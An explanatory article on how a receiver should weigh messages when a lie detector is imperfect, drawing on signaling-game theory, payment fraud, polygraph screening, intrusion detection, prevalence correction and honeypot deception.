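# Deciding whether to trust a message when a lie detector is imperfect

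## The sender, the receiver and the detector

People who must act on someone else's word often have some way of spotting lies, but it seldom works perfectly. Email filters, polygraphs and audit software all miss some lies and raise some false alarms. Game theorists describe this situation with a *sender*, who knows some fact and sends a message about it, and a *receiver*, who does not know the fact and must act after reading the message. A *detector* examines the message and sometimes raises an alarm. What the receiver should then believe depends on how often the detector errs, how often people lie, and whether the sender has anticipated the receiver's reaction.

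A payments clerk receives an email from a supplier saying that its bank details have changed and asking for the next invoice to be paid into the new account. The mail filter has marked the email as suspicious. Criminals often use such notices. *This Ontario small business lost $36,000 in an email scam* (Foran, 2026) describes a firm that lost that sum to criminals posing as a business contact. In Britain, invoice and mandate scams, in which a criminal redirects a genuine supplier payment, cost victims £41.3 million in 2025, according to UK Finance figures in *Why invoice fraud remains a business risk as payments go digital* (Salvador, 2026). For the wider category of business email compromise, IC3, the FBI's centre for reports of internet crime, lists $3 billion in losses for the same year. But suppliers do change banks, and a clerk who ignored every notice would soon send genuine suppliers'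 payments to closed accounts.

The clerk can use four things to decide. The first is the *prior*, p, which is the probability the clerk would have given, before opening the email, that this supplier had changed banks. The second is the message itself, and the third is whether the filter raises an alarm, since a missing alarm is evidence too. The fourth is *verification*, a further check such as ringing the supplier on a number already on file, which takes time but gives more certainty than the filter. How much certainty the clerk needs depends on the *stakes*, the loss from each kind of wrong action. Here, the clerk could pay a thief or pay an honest supplier late.

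The *state* is whether the supplier has changed banks. A *lie* is a message whose literal content does not match the state. In the formal definition from *Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2019), a message with the accepted meaning "the state is one of these" is a lie if the true state is not among them. The definition does not refer to motives or consequences.

The *lying rate*, ℓ, is the share of messages of a given kind that are lies. It is easy to confuse with the prior, p. Suppose the clerk's firm has 1,000 suppliers and 10 of them change banks in a year, so p is 1%. All 10 notify the clerk, and fraudsters send notices in the names of 10 suppliers that have not changed banks. Half of the 20 notices are lies, so ℓ is 50% for notices of this kind. Even a message that is false half the time can carry a lot of information. In this case, reading a notice raises the clerk's estimate of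 the chance that the supplier has changed banks from 1% to 50%.

### Two error rates

*Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence* (Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu, 2018) describes a detector by two numbers. The *true positive rate* β is the probability of an alarm when the message is a lie, and the *false positive rate* α is the probability of an alarm when the message is true. The paper assumes without loss of generality that β is at least as large as α. If β were smaller, the receiver could treat the absence of an alarm as the sign of a lie.

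Suppose a detector flags 90% of lies (β = 0.9) and 30% of truths (α = 0.3). Among the clerk's 20 notices, it would flag on average 9 of the 10 lies and 3 of the 10 honest ones. This detector is *aggressive*, meaning that β is above 1 − α, so it wrongly flags truths more often (30%) than it misses lies (10%). A detector with β below 1 − α is *conservative*, and an *equal-error* detector makes both mistakes at the same rate.

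The two rates usually move together. *Deception by Design* (Pawlick and Zhu, 2015) gives the example of an attacker who wants to know whether a computer is a honeypot, a decoy that network defenders set out for intruders. Decoys may run on virtual machines, where certain processor instructions take longer than on real hardware, so the attacker times those instructions and treats anything slower than some cut-off as a decoy. A lower cut-off catches more decoys but also mislabels more real machines, and no setting improves one rate without worsening the other. A detector's *ROC curve* (receiver operating characteristic) is the set of pairs (α, β) it can reach as its threshold moves. The curve runs from (0, 0), where the alarm never sounds, to (1, 1), where it always does.

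A lie detector responds to whether the message matches the state, not to the state itself, so an alarm is of little use to someone who has not read the message. With two possible states, the receiver can combine the message and the alarm. For example, an alarm after the message "changed" is evidence for "not changed". With more states, the receiver learns less about the true state, even when the message is certainly a lie. If a clerk knows that a supplier lied in claiming that an invoice is for £4,000, the clerk learns only that the right figure is something else.

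This also lets the sender choose which error rate applies by choosing what to write. The sender could not do this if the detector measured the state directly. With the detector above, a lie has a 90% chance of setting off an alarm and a true message has a 30% chance, whatever the state is.

### Lies that deceive nobody

Sobel distinguishes lying from deceiving. One can recognise a lie by comparing the words with the facts, but deception depends on what the receiver comes to believe. In Sobel's definition, a message deceives when the sender could have sent a different one that would have left the receiver's beliefs closer to the truth. With two states, beliefs are closer to the truth when they assign a higher probability to the true state.

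If a receiver knows that a sender always lies, the receiver can reverse each message and always be right, so none of the lies deceives. The everyday form of this is puffery. Sobel's examples are sellers' inflated claims and letters of recommendation that readers discount. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, explains why such inflation persists when it fools no one. If readers expect every referee to exaggerate by one grade, a referee who honestly calls a good student "good" leads them to think the student is only fair. Bertomeu and Cheynel (2026), in *Truth and Deception*, make the related point that a literally true message can mislead a receiver who expects bias and corrects for it.

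A perfect lie detector could be useless. For example, it would flag every reference letter in a pile, and a reader who already discounts such letters would learn nothing from it.

Lies do damage when they are mixed with truthful messages. In one of Sobel's examples, with numbers added, a product is equally likely to be good or bad. The seller of a good product always says "good", and the seller of a bad one says "good" half the time and "bad" the other half. A buyer who knows this and hears "good" concludes that the product is good with probability two in three, which is right on average. But when the product is bad, the seller who says "good" still deceives this buyer, despite the buyer's correct reasoning, because the buyer gives the truth a probability of only one in three, whereas hearing "bad" would have made them certain of it.

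### Cheap talk and the opposed sender

Economists use the term *cheap talk* for what Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, called "costless, nonbinding, nonverifiable communication". Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, reject both the view that such talk generally leads to efficient outcomes and the view that it is never credible. Its credibility depends largely on how far the sender and receiver want the same thing. The sender has no reason to hide anything if their payoffs coincide, but if their payoffs are opposed, the message conveys nothing useful, and a very small game shows why.

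The state is A with probability 60% and B with probability 40%. The sender sees the state and says "A" or "B", and the receiver then guesses the state. The receiver gets 1 point if the guess is right, and the sender gets 1 point if it is wrong. If the receiver believes the messages, the sender does best to lie every time. The receiver is then always wrong and would do better to guess the opposite of each message. But if the receiver does that, the sender does best to tell the truth, and the receiver is always wrong again.

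Neither arrangement is an *equilibrium*, a pair of strategies in which neither side can gain by changing its own and the receiver's beliefs follow from the sender's strategy by Bayes' rule (the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence). If the receiver guessed A even slightly more often after "A" than after "B", the sender would say "B" whenever the state was A and "A" whenever it was B, and a receiver who understood this would change strategy. In equilibrium, the guess therefore cannot depend on the message. The receiver guesses A every time and is right 60% of the time, the same as with no message.

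The sender might, for instance, toss a fair coin to decide what to say. Half of all messages are then lies, but none of them deceives in Sobel's sense, because the receiver ignores them and keeps the same beliefs. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium. Wolitzky (2024) notes in *Lecture 4* that every cheap-talk game has one. When the sender's and receiver's interests are opposed, there is no better equilibrium.

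Pawlick and Zhu find the same outcome in network defence. Their defender can label decoys as real machines and real machines as decoys, and wants the attacker to guess wrong. The attacker gains 15 from breaking into a real machine, loses 22 on a decoy and gets nothing by withdrawing. In equilibrium the attacker ignores the labels and considers only the prior share of real machines in the network, attacking every machine if that share is above 22/37 (about 59%) and none otherwise.

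### Between random alarms and perfect ones

The receiver now has a detector that sounds an alarm with probability β when the message is a lie and α when it is true. If β equals α, the receiver learns nothing from the alarm, and the game is ordinary cheap talk. If β is 1 and α is 0, every lie sets off the alarm and no truth does, so a receiver who hears "A" with an alarm knows that the state is B.

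Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu identify the case of a perfect detector with *verifiable disclosure*, a family of games that Grossman and Milgrom introduced separately in 1981, in which the sender may withhold information but cannot lie. Withholding usually fails too. The sender with the best news has every reason to reveal it, so the receiver takes silence as a sign of worse news. That gives the sender with the next-best news a reason to speak, and the same reasoning repeats until all the information is revealed. The match is a little loose, since a sender facing a perfect detector can still lie, though the lie won't fool the receiver.

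Some detectors are perfect in one direction only. If α = 0, an alarm proves that the message is a lie, but the absence of an alarm proves nothing. If β = 1, the absence of an alarm proves that the message is true. The detector that flags 90% of lies and 30% of truths can't prove either. A sender who faces it has to weigh the gain from a lie against the chance of an alarm. Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu analyse this game in full.

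Kartik had already connected the same two extremes using a cost of lying instead of a detector. The cost might come from fines after an audit, the work of falsifying records, or a dislike of lying. The number k measures its size. When k = 0, the model is one of cheap talk, and as k grows without limit, senders come close to telling the truth.

Kartik's worked example illustrates the intermediate case. The sender's type is a number drawn evenly from 0 to 1. The receiver wants to estimate it correctly, the sender wants the estimate to be too high by an amount b, and exaggerating reduces the sender's payoff by k times the square of the exaggeration. Each type has to exaggerate to distinguish itself from lower types, but no claim can exceed 1, so the highest types end up making the same claim. In the equilibria Kartik studies, the share of types that can reveal themselves is at most 1 − (b/k)(1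 − e^(−k/b)). This limit is 5% when k is a tenth of b, 37% when the two are equal, and 90% when k is ten times b.

A penalty for lying discourages the sender but leaves the receiver with only the message to go on, while a detector gives the receiver extra evidence and exposes the liar only to the risk of being disbelieved. Bertomeu and Cheynel find that when words fit the facts badly, a heavier penalty for untruth reduces exaggeration but makes the message less informative, because it holds the sender to the imperfect literal wording. A penalty for deception leads to more exaggeration, of a predictable kind, and a more informative message.

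### Two kinds of sender

The honeypot defender wants the receiver to be wrong in every state, attacking the decoys and leaving the real machines alone. The fraudster who writes to the payments clerk, by contrast, wants one particular action, payment into the new account, and doesn't care whether it is correct. *Trust-Aware Embodied Bayesian Persuasion for Mixed-Autonomy* (2025) describes a textbook case in which a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge starts with a 30% belief in guilt and would therefore acquit.

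Without a detector, cheap talk with either kind of sender has only uninformative equilibria. Wolitzky lists both cases, and *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) proves the result for a setting in which every type of sender prefers more cooperation from the receiver. The clerk's notices were informative, with 50% of them true, only because there were so few fraudsters. If false notices cost nothing and carried no risk, fraudsters could send them in the names of all 990 suppliers who had not moved. The lying rate would rise to 99%, and a notice would leave the clerk's estimate of the chance that a supplier had moved at its original 1%.

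The two senders differ once they can *commit*, which means fixing in advance a rule for which message to send in each state, and being held to it. *Truth Revelation, Information Hiding, or Misinformation* (Kazıklı, Gezici and Yüksel, 2026) proves that a sender whose payoffs are exactly the reverse of the receiver's still sends an uninformative message. The prosecutor, by contrast, can do better by committing to a rule that reveals part of the truth.

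An opposed sender may have reason to lie in either state, so either message could be false. The prosecutor has a motive to lie only when the defendant is innocent, and only by claiming guilt. If the prosecutor says the evidence clears the defendant and the detector raises an alarm, the judge has good reason to think the alarm is false.

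## Combining a message with an alarm when the sender does not adapt

Some liars don't adjust to how any one receiver decides. A fraudster who emails the same bank-change notice to thousands of firms won't send fewer because one clerk has installed a better mail filter. The clerk can therefore treat the lying rate ℓ as fixed, much as a doctor treats the rate of a disease, and use Bayes' rule to calculate how much an alarm should change the estimate. If the sender did adapt, ℓ would depend on how the clerk decides, and Bayes' rule alone would not be enough.

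In Pawlick and colleagues' model, the receiver updates twice, first on the message and then on the alarm. After reading the notice, the clerk put the probability that the supplier had changed banks at 50%. The detector with β = 0.9 and α = 0.3 (the 90/30 detector) would flag 12 of the 20 notices. Only 3 of those 12 are honest, so an alarm lowers the clerk's estimate from 50% to 25%. Of the 8 notices it would not flag, 7 are honest, so the absence of an alarm raises the estimate from 50% to 87.5%.

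The calculation is quicker in odds. The odds of a lie are the probability that the message is a lie divided by the probability that it is true. Each new piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its *likelihood ratio*, which is how much more probable that evidence is if the message is a lie than if it is true:

odds of a lie after an alarm = ℓ/(1 − ℓ) × β/α

odds of a lie after no alarm = ℓ/(1 − ℓ) × (1 − β)/(1 − α)

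For the 90/30 detector, an alarm multiplies the odds that the message is a lie by 0.9/0.3, or 3, and the absence of an alarm multiplies them by 0.1/0.7, or 1/7. The absence of an alarm is therefore stronger evidence of truth than an alarm is of a lie.

Few receivers face a lying rate of 50%. Suppose instead that 5% of messages are lies, so the odds that a message is a lie start at 1 to 19. An alarm raises them to 3 to 19, a probability of about 14%, and no alarm lowers them to 1 to 133, or about 0.75%. Counting gives the same result for a batch of 1,000 messages, of which 50 are lies and 950 are true. The detector flags 45 of the lies and 285 of the truths, so only 45 of the 330 flagged messages are lies. Among the 670 unflagged messages, 5 are lies.

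If the false positive rate falls from 30% to 1% and the true positive rate stays at 90%, an alarm multiplies the odds of a lie by 90, and the probability of a lie after an alarm rises from 14% to about 83%. The probability of a lie after silence changes little, from 0.75% to 0.53%. Raising the true positive rate from 90% to 100% instead, with the false positive rate still at 30%, would raise the probability of a lie after an alarm to only 15%, but silence would prove the message true. When lies are rare, the value of an alarm therefore depends mostly on the false positive rate, and the value of silence depends mostly on the true positive rate.

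### Very rare lies

Agencies that screen their staff for spies face a lying rate far below 5%. The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) calculates the expected results of polygraph tests on 10,000 employees, 10 of whom are spies. It assumes an accuracy index (the area under the ROC curve) of 0.90, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect test. The council thought 0.90 was higher than anyone could expect of a polygraph in the field. The calculation covers two thresholds, a sensitive one that catches most spies and a strict one that passes most loyal employees.

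| Threshold and result | Spies | Loyal employees | Share who are spies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive, fail | 8 | 1,598 | 0.5% |
| Sensitive, pass | 2 | 8,392 | 0.02% |
| Strict, fail | 2 | 39 | 4.9% |
| Strict, pass | 8 | 9,951 | 0.08% |

At the sensitive threshold, 80% of spies and 16% of loyal employees fail, so a failed test has a likelihood ratio of 5. The National Research Council also applied this test to 10,000 criminal suspects, half of them guilty. Of the 4,800 suspects who fail, 4,000 (83%) are guilty. The test is equally good in both settings, but a likelihood ratio of 5 raises even odds to 5 to 1 and odds of 1 to 999 to only about 1 to 200.

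For this reason the National Research Council concluded that the base rate, the share of examinees who are lying, matters far more than the test's accuracy or its threshold. Its measure was the number of innocent people who fail for each guilty person who fails, which is about 1,000 times higher when one examinee in 1,000 is guilty than when half are.

The council also worried about people who pass. At the strict threshold, passing lowers the chance that someone is a spy only from 0.1% to 0.08%, because 8 of the 10 spies pass too. Yet after talking to officials at several federal agencies, the council believed that many of them regarded anyone who had passed as cleared. It concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough to justify relying on it to screen federal employees. Congress directed the Department of Energy to revamp its polygraph programme with the council's report in mind,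 according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2009).

The table is hypothetical, and nobody knows how many spies work in any agency. The accuracy figure is also uncertain. The 57 studies behind the council's estimates all concerned specific incidents, typically mock crimes in a laboratory, and the council judged their quality to be well short of desirable. It expected the polygraph to be less accurate in real screening than these studies suggest. If so, the table overstates the polygraph's performance.

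In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) made the same argument about software that searches a computer network's logs for intruders. An intruder with a stolen password is in effect lying about who they are. Axelsson imagined a small site with 1,000,000 log entries a day and two intrusions, each affecting ten entries, so that one entry in 50,000 comes from an intruder.

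Suppose the software catches every intrusion and wrongly flags one in every 100,000 harmless entries. An alarm then has a likelihood ratio of 100,000, which raises odds of 1 to 50,000 to only 2 to 1, so about a third of alarms are still false. If the software wrongly flags one in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms are real. Axelsson treated each group of ten entries as one event, giving 100,000 events a day. With one in 1,000 wrongly flagged, a security officer would receive 100 false alarms a day along with the two real ones. The 90/30 detector would produce about 30,000 false alarms a day.

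Missed intrusions reduce the value of an alarm much less than false alarms do. At one false alarm per 100,000, lowering the detection rate from 100% to 70% reduces the share of alarms that are real only from 66% to 58%. Axelsson compared the requirement with published tests of detectors and found that several, including all those that flag anything unusual, had false alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high. Some others came close to meeting it, including the best system in an evaluation for the US military, but Axelsson doubted whether the test traffic was realistic enough to settle the matter.

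Axelsson acknowledged that the base rate was a guess. The assumption that an intrusion touches only ten log entries also matters a great deal. Someone who uses a stolen account for weeks leaves many more traces. Software that evaluates the whole account rather than a single event has a higher base rate and more evidence.

### When a detector can change the decision

The right response to a flagged message depends on the stakes, and a message that is probably true may still be too dangerous to accept. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes this dilemma for network managers. Responding to every alarm is expensive when most are false, but a manager who ignores them all gets no benefit from the detector.

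Let L be the loss from accepting a lie and C the loss from rejecting a truth. Accepting a message costs L if it is a lie, so its expected cost is L times the probability of a lie. The expected cost of rejecting it is C times the probability that it is true. The receiver should reject when the first is larger, which happens when

odds of a lie > C/L

The National Research Council gives an equivalent rule from medical diagnosis, in which a doctor compares the likelihood ratio of the evidence with a cut-off that depends on how common the disease is and how serious each of the two errors would be.

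The rule shows when a detector is of any use. An alarm and a silence leave the receiver with two different odds of a lie. If both are above C/L, the receiver should reject the message whether or not the alarm sounds. If both are below it, the receiver should accept either way. The detector can change the decision only if C/L lies between them:

ℓ/(1 − ℓ) × (1 − β)/(1 − α) < C/L < ℓ/(1 − ℓ) × β/α

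With the 90/30 detector and a lying rate of 5%, the odds that a message is a lie are 1/133 without an alarm and 3/19 with one. The receiver should therefore follow the detector only if accepting a lie is between about 6 and 133 times as bad as rejecting a truth. Outside that range, the receiver should ignore the detector. The table gives the total loss on 1,000 messages under three policies, counting each rejected truth as a loss of 1.

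| Loss from each accepted lie | Accept everything | Reject only flagged messages | Reject everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 150 | 300 | 950 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 385 | 950 |
| 200 | 10,000 | 1,285 | 950 |

In the middle row, the detector cuts the loss from 950 to 385. In the top row, a receiver who obeys the detector loses twice as much as one who has switched it off, because it prevents 45 minor mistakes but causes 285 new ones. In the bottom row, the five lies it misses do so much harm that the receiver should refuse even messages that pass.

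The detector is most valuable when the receiver would otherwise be undecided. Here that happens when accepting a lie is 19 times as bad as rejecting a truth, because accepting everything and rejecting everything then both give a total loss of 950. Following the detector reduces the loss to 380. The detector's value shrinks as the ratio moves away from 19 in either direction, and reaches zero at the two ends of the range.

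The top of the range, 133, is 21 times the bottom. This factor is the likelihood ratio of an alarm divided by that of a silence, 3 ÷ 1/7, and depends only on the detector. The lying rate determines the range's position. If the two errors are equally harmful, the 90/30 detector is worth consulting only when between 25% and 87.5% of messages are lies, as with the clerk's notices, at 50%. Cutting the false positive rate to 1% raises the factor from 21 to 891, and at a lying rate of 5% that detector is useful even if accepting a lie is somewhat less harmful than rejecting a truth.

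The polygraph figures give a more extreme case. Suppose an agency could only keep or dismiss each employee. At the sensitive threshold, dismissing everyone who fails makes sense only if keeping a spy does at least 200 times as much harm as dismissing a loyal employee. If keeping a spy does more than about 4,200 times as much harm, the agency should dismiss everyone, including those who pass. In practice, an agency has other options, and the council advised that a failed test should lead only to further investigation.

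### Estimating the lying rate from the alarms

All of these calculations need a value for ℓ, and receivers seldom know it. They can estimate it from the alarm rate A, the share of messages that the detector flags. Flagged messages are either lies that it catches or truths that it flags by mistake, so

A = βℓ + α(1 − ℓ), and therefore ℓ = (A − α)/(β − α)

If the 90/30 detector flags 33% of messages, the estimated share of lies is 0.03/0.6, or 5%. In *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, Edwards, Zivich and colleagues trace the formula to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on disease screening.

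The uncorrected alarm rate can be very misleading. The same correction formula applies when one language model grades another's answers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives an example in which the grader passes 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones. Its raw pass rate overstates the share of correct answers when the true share is below 75% and understates it when the true share is above 75%. Likewise, the 90/30 detector's alarm rate overstates lying when fewer than 75% of messages are lies.

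The corrected figure is very sensitive to the false positive rate. The 90/30 detector would flag 30% of messages if nobody lied, so the estimate of 5% is based on only the other three percentage points of the 33% alarm rate. If the true false positive rate is 28%, the same alarm rate means that 8.1% of messages are lies. If it is 32%, only 1.7% are. At 33% the estimate is zero, and above that it is negative. The chance that a flagged message is a lie also changes, from 14% to 22% if the false positive rate is 28%, and to 5% if it is 32%. Mistakes about β matter less. If the detector catches 80% of lies instead of 90%, the estimate rises only from 5% to 6%.

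To measure α, the receiver has to run the detector on messages known to be true. With a hundred such messages, the uncertainty in α alone would put a standard error of about 7 percentage points on an estimate of 5%, according to the variance formula that Edwards and colleagues give. Reducing that standard error to 1 point would take about 5,300 messages.

Edwards and colleagues describe a study of pregnant women in East Africa in which 12 of 225 rapid HIV tests (5.3%) came back positive. The test's false positive rate was estimated in a separate trial of just 32 people without HIV, one of whom tested positive. The corrected estimate of prevalence was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. It would have been about 5.7% if none of the 32 had tested positive, and about −1% if two had.

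This problem affected a prominent study early in the Covid-19 pandemic. In April 2020, researchers tested 3,330 residents of Santa Clara County, California, for coronavirus antibodies, and 50 of them, or 1.5%, tested positive. After adjusting for the sample's make-up, the researchers estimated that 2.5% to 4.2% of residents had antibodies, which implied 50 to 85 times as many infections as official cases. The test had given 2 false positives in 401 samples known to be negative, a rate of 0.5%. But if the true false-positive rate was 1.5%, all 50 positive results could have been false. Gelman and Carpenter (2020), in *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*, accounted for this uncertainty and estimated that 0 to 1.8% of residents had antibodies.

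Gelman and Carpenter's method starts with probability distributions for α, β and ℓ, all restricted to values between 0 and 1, and updates the three together. This rules out negative estimates, which the simple formula often produces when data are scarce. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), for example, the correction pushed three of four rates for a film catalogue below zero because false positives were measured on only three labelled examples. The Bayesian method can't supply missing information, though. When Gelman and Carpenter allowed the error rates to differ between laboratories and made only weak assumptions about how much, the range for Santa Clara widened to 0–16%.

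The formula divides by β − α, so a poor detector magnifies errors. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that estimates become unstable when this difference is small. The difference is 0.6 for the 90/30 detector. If it were 0.1, an error of one percentage point in the alarm rate would become an error of ten points in the estimated lying rate.

When a detector misses most lies, a lack of alarms is weak evidence of honesty. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied AI judges that look for faults in the work of automated transaction agents. In one dataset the judge flagged nothing, so the formula had nothing to correct. Suppose a detector catches 20% of lies and never flags a truth. If it raises no alarm in 100 messages, the lying rate could still be as high as 15%, because at that rate 100 messages would raise no alarm about one time in 20.

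Even good measurements of α and β on one set of messages may not apply to the messages the receiver gets. For example, a clerk whose software vendor measured false positives on personal email knows little about how often the filter flags honest invoices. Edwards and colleagues think the lack of suitable information about error rates is perhaps the largest barrier to using the method.

### Scores and alarms

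Most detectors compute a score and sound the alarm when it passes a threshold. Polygraph examiners, for example, usually reduce a range of values to "significant response", "no significant response" or "inconclusive". A receiver who sees only the category cannot tell a message that barely set off the alarm from one that set it off by a wide margin.

Suppose the 90/30 detector's alarms come in two strengths. Half of all lies set off a strong alarm and 40% a weak one, while 5% of truths set off a strong alarm and 25% a weak one. The totals are still 90% and 30%. A strong alarm has a likelihood ratio of 10, and a weak one 1.6. At a lying rate of 5%, the chance of a lie is about 34% after a strong alarm and 8% after a weak one. The 14% figure for all alarms is a weighted average of the two.

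Knowing whether an alarm is strong can change what the receiver should do. If accepting a lie is ten times as bad as rejecting a truth, the receiver should reject a message when the odds of a lie are above 1 to 10. A receiver who can't tell strong alarms from others should then reject every flagged message, for a total loss of 335 on 1,000 messages. One who can should reject only after a strong alarm, which reduces the loss to about 298. The detector also becomes useful at lower stakes, because strong alarms are worth acting on once accepting a lie is about twice as bad as rejecting a truth. For alarms in general, it must be six times as bad.

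Seeing the score can't hurt a receiver who knows what it means, since they can always ignore the extra detail and apply the threshold themselves. But a score is not a probability, so to use a score of 7, the receiver has to know how often lies and truths each score 7. Estimating these frequencies for every score takes many more labelled examples than estimating two error rates. The number of examples needed grows quickly when the detector reports several scores at once. Five scores with ten possible values each make 100,000 combinations, and the National Research Council notes that estimating the probability of every combination directly would take a sample much larger than that.

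### When the message and the alarm overlap

Receivers usually notice things about a message for themselves. The clerk may find a notice suspicious because it demands payment today, and the filter may flag it too. Multiplying the two likelihood ratios is correct only if the two pieces of evidence are *conditionally independent*. This means that among lies, urgent messages are as likely as others to set off the alarm, and that the same holds among truths.

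Suppose 60% of false notices and 20% of honest ones are urgent, so urgency has a likelihood ratio of 3, the same as an alarm from the 90/30 detector. If the two are independent, multiplying the ratios gives an urgent, flagged notice odds of 9 to 19 of being a lie, or about 32%. But the filter may look partly for urgent language and flag every urgent notice, true or false. An alarm on an urgent notice then adds no information, and the chance of a lie is 14%. For a calm notice that sets off the alarm, multiplying gives 7%, but the correct figure is again 14%, because the filter must have found something other than urgency.

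Velsko (2013), in *Conditional Dependence in Microbial Forensic Assays*, gives an example in which two pieces of evidence are independent under one hypothesis but not under the other. Investigators find traces of anthrax DNA in the home of someone they suspect of posting anthrax, and the suspect works in a veterinary laboratory that has handled the disease. The job doesn't affect the chance of finding traces if the suspect is guilty, but it greatly raises that chance if the suspect is innocent, because laboratory staff can carry contamination home. The traces are therefore much weaker evidence against this suspect than they would be against an accountant.

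How much a second detector adds also depends on whether it is independent of the first. At a lying rate of 5%, two alarms from independent 90/30 detectors would raise the chance of a lie to 32%, and three would raise it to 59%. But two filters that learned from the same examples of fraud will tend to flag the same honest messages, so the second alarm adds little. Human judges can lose their independence by talking to each other. If polygraph examiners see their colleagues' verdicts before giving their own, they will agree more often, but the National Research Council warns that the final decision would probably be less accurate. It also found no study that directly measured how much a polygraph adds to the other information agencies already have about their staff.

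Pawlick and colleagues avoid these complications by giving their detector a single α and a single β for every message. Real error rates often vary, and may depend on the same things that made the receiver suspicious. The National Research Council cites evidence that truthful people whom others believe to be guilty may react to a polygraph much as liars do. An examiner who assigns such a person a higher probability of lying should therefore also use a higher false positive rate. If suspicion raises the probability of lying from 5% to 20% and the false positive rate from 30% to 45%, the chance of a lie after an alarm is 33%, compared with the 43% calculated from the detector's average error rates.

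## What to do when the sender wants the receiver to be wrong

When the sender adapts, the lying rate depends on what the receiver does with the message, and the receiver's best action depends on the lying rate. Pawlick and colleagues address this circularity by looking for an equilibrium in a model where the sender always wants the receiver to be wrong and the receiver has an imperfect detector.

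In this cheap-talk game, chance picks the state, 0 or 1, and only the sender sees it. The sender then sends message 0 or message 1, and the detector raises an alarm or stays silent. Finally, the receiver chooses action 0 or 1. The receiver gains if the action matches the state, and the sender gains if it doesn't.

The paper's worked example is a honeypot network, where the defender is the sender and the attacker is the receiver. State 0 is a real machine and state 1 is a decoy, so the prior p is the share of decoys. A real machine normally looks busy, and a decoy looks idle because nobody uses it. The defender can reverse either appearance, for example with a program that simulates mouse movements on a decoy or a policy that limits visible activity on a real machine. Looking busy therefore serves as the label "real", and looking idle as the label "decoy". The attacker sometimes notices the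 deception, for instance when all of a machine's traffic comes from one automated source.

The stakes are again 15 for a real machine and 22 for a decoy, so attacking is worthwhile only if the chance of a decoy is below 15/37, or about 41%. The attacker uses the 90/30 detector.

### Why the sender never reveals the state

If the defender labels every machine honestly, an attacker who understands this will believe every label and dismiss every alarm as false. But then the defender could label a real machine "decoy", and the attacker would leave it alone even if the alarm sounded. Honest labelling therefore fails, as it does without a detector, and so does reversing every label.

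Even if the detector never raised a false alarm, the defender would still have a reason to lie. The attacker could trust every alarm, but a detector that catches 90% of lies would still miss one in ten. The defender would prefer that chance to labeling a real machine honestly, which guarantees an attack. Only a detector that caught every lie and never flagged a truth would remove the temptation.

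### Five ranges of the prior

At the other extreme, the defender could put the same label on every machine, which game theorists call *pooling*. The attacker then learns nothing from the label but can still learn from the alarm, because the label is true of one kind of machine and false of the other. If every label is "real", only the decoys' labels are lies, so an alarm multiplies the odds that a machine is a decoy by 3, and silence divides them by 7. If every label is "decoy", only the real machines' labels are lies, so an alarm divides those odds by 3, and silence multiplies them by 7.

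The attacker should withdraw when the odds of a decoy are above 15 to 22. If every label is "real" and the alarm sounds, this happens when the odds before the alarm are above 5 to 22, so decoys make up more than 5/27 (about 19%) of the network. The same calculation gives the other three boundaries.

| Label on every machine | Alarm? | Effect on the odds of a decoy | Attacker withdraws if the share of decoys is above |
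|---|---|---|---|
| "Decoy" | No | × 7 | 9% |
| "Real" | Yes | × 3 | 19% |
| "Decoy" | Yes | ÷ 3 | 67% |
| "Real" | No | ÷ 7 | 83% |

If fewer than 9% of machines are decoys, the attacker attacks every machine, regardless of its label or whether the alarm sounds. If more than 83% are decoys, the attacker withdraws from every machine. In both cases the label doesn't affect what the attacker does, so the defender can use either one.

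Between these extremes, the attacker's response to at least one of the labels depends on the alarm, and the defender can't keep putting that label on every machine. Suppose the defender labels every machine "real" and the attacker attacks only when there is no alarm. That label is a lie on a decoy, so it sets off the alarm 90% of the time, and the decoy is attacked only 10% of the time. The defender wants attacks on decoys and not on real machines, and can do better by labelling some machines "decoy", however the attacker responds to that label. If the attacker attacks machines labelled "decoy" only when there is an alarm, false alarms will bring an attack on a decoy 30% of the time. If the attacker attacks all machines with that label, or only those that don't set off the alarm, decoys are attacked even more often. If the attacker never attacks machines with that label, the defender can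 protect the real machines by labelling them "decoy".

Suppose that 15% of machines are decoys. If the defender labels every machine "real", a flagged machine has a 35% chance of being a decoy. The attacker spares a machine only if that chance is above 41%, so he attacks flagged machines too, and the defender has no reason to change the labels. If the defender labeled every machine "decoy", an unflagged machine would have a 55% chance of being a decoy. The attacker would spare unflagged machines and attack flagged ones, so this labeling could not last. Of the two labelings, only "real" lasts when 9% to 19% of machines are decoys, and only "decoy" lasts when 67% to 83% are.

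Between 19% and 67%, the attacker would act on the alarm whichever label the defender used, so neither label can last on its own.

| Share of decoys | Defender's labels | Attacker's response |
|---|---|---|
| Below 9% | All "real" or all "decoy" | Attacks everything |
| 9% to 19% | All "real" | Attacks everything |
| 19% to 67% | A mixture | Uses the label and the alarm |
| 67% to 83% | All "decoy" | Withdraws from everything |
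| Above 83% | All "real" or all "decoy" | Withdraws from everything |

*Quantitative Models of Imperfect Deception in Network Security* (Pawlick and Zhu, 2017) compares these results with the game without a detector, where the defender can use either label at any prior. With an aggressive detector, such as the 90/30 one, the defender in the second and fourth ranges can use only the label that is true of most machines.

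The pooling equilibria depend on what the attacker would believe after seeing a label that never appears in equilibrium. If every machine is labeled "real", the attacker must also be willing to attack a machine unexpectedly labeled "decoy", which requires believing that it is at least 59% likely to be real. The definition of equilibrium allows this belief because Bayes' rule doesn't determine beliefs after an event with probability zero. If the attacker believed something else, the defender might want to change the labels.

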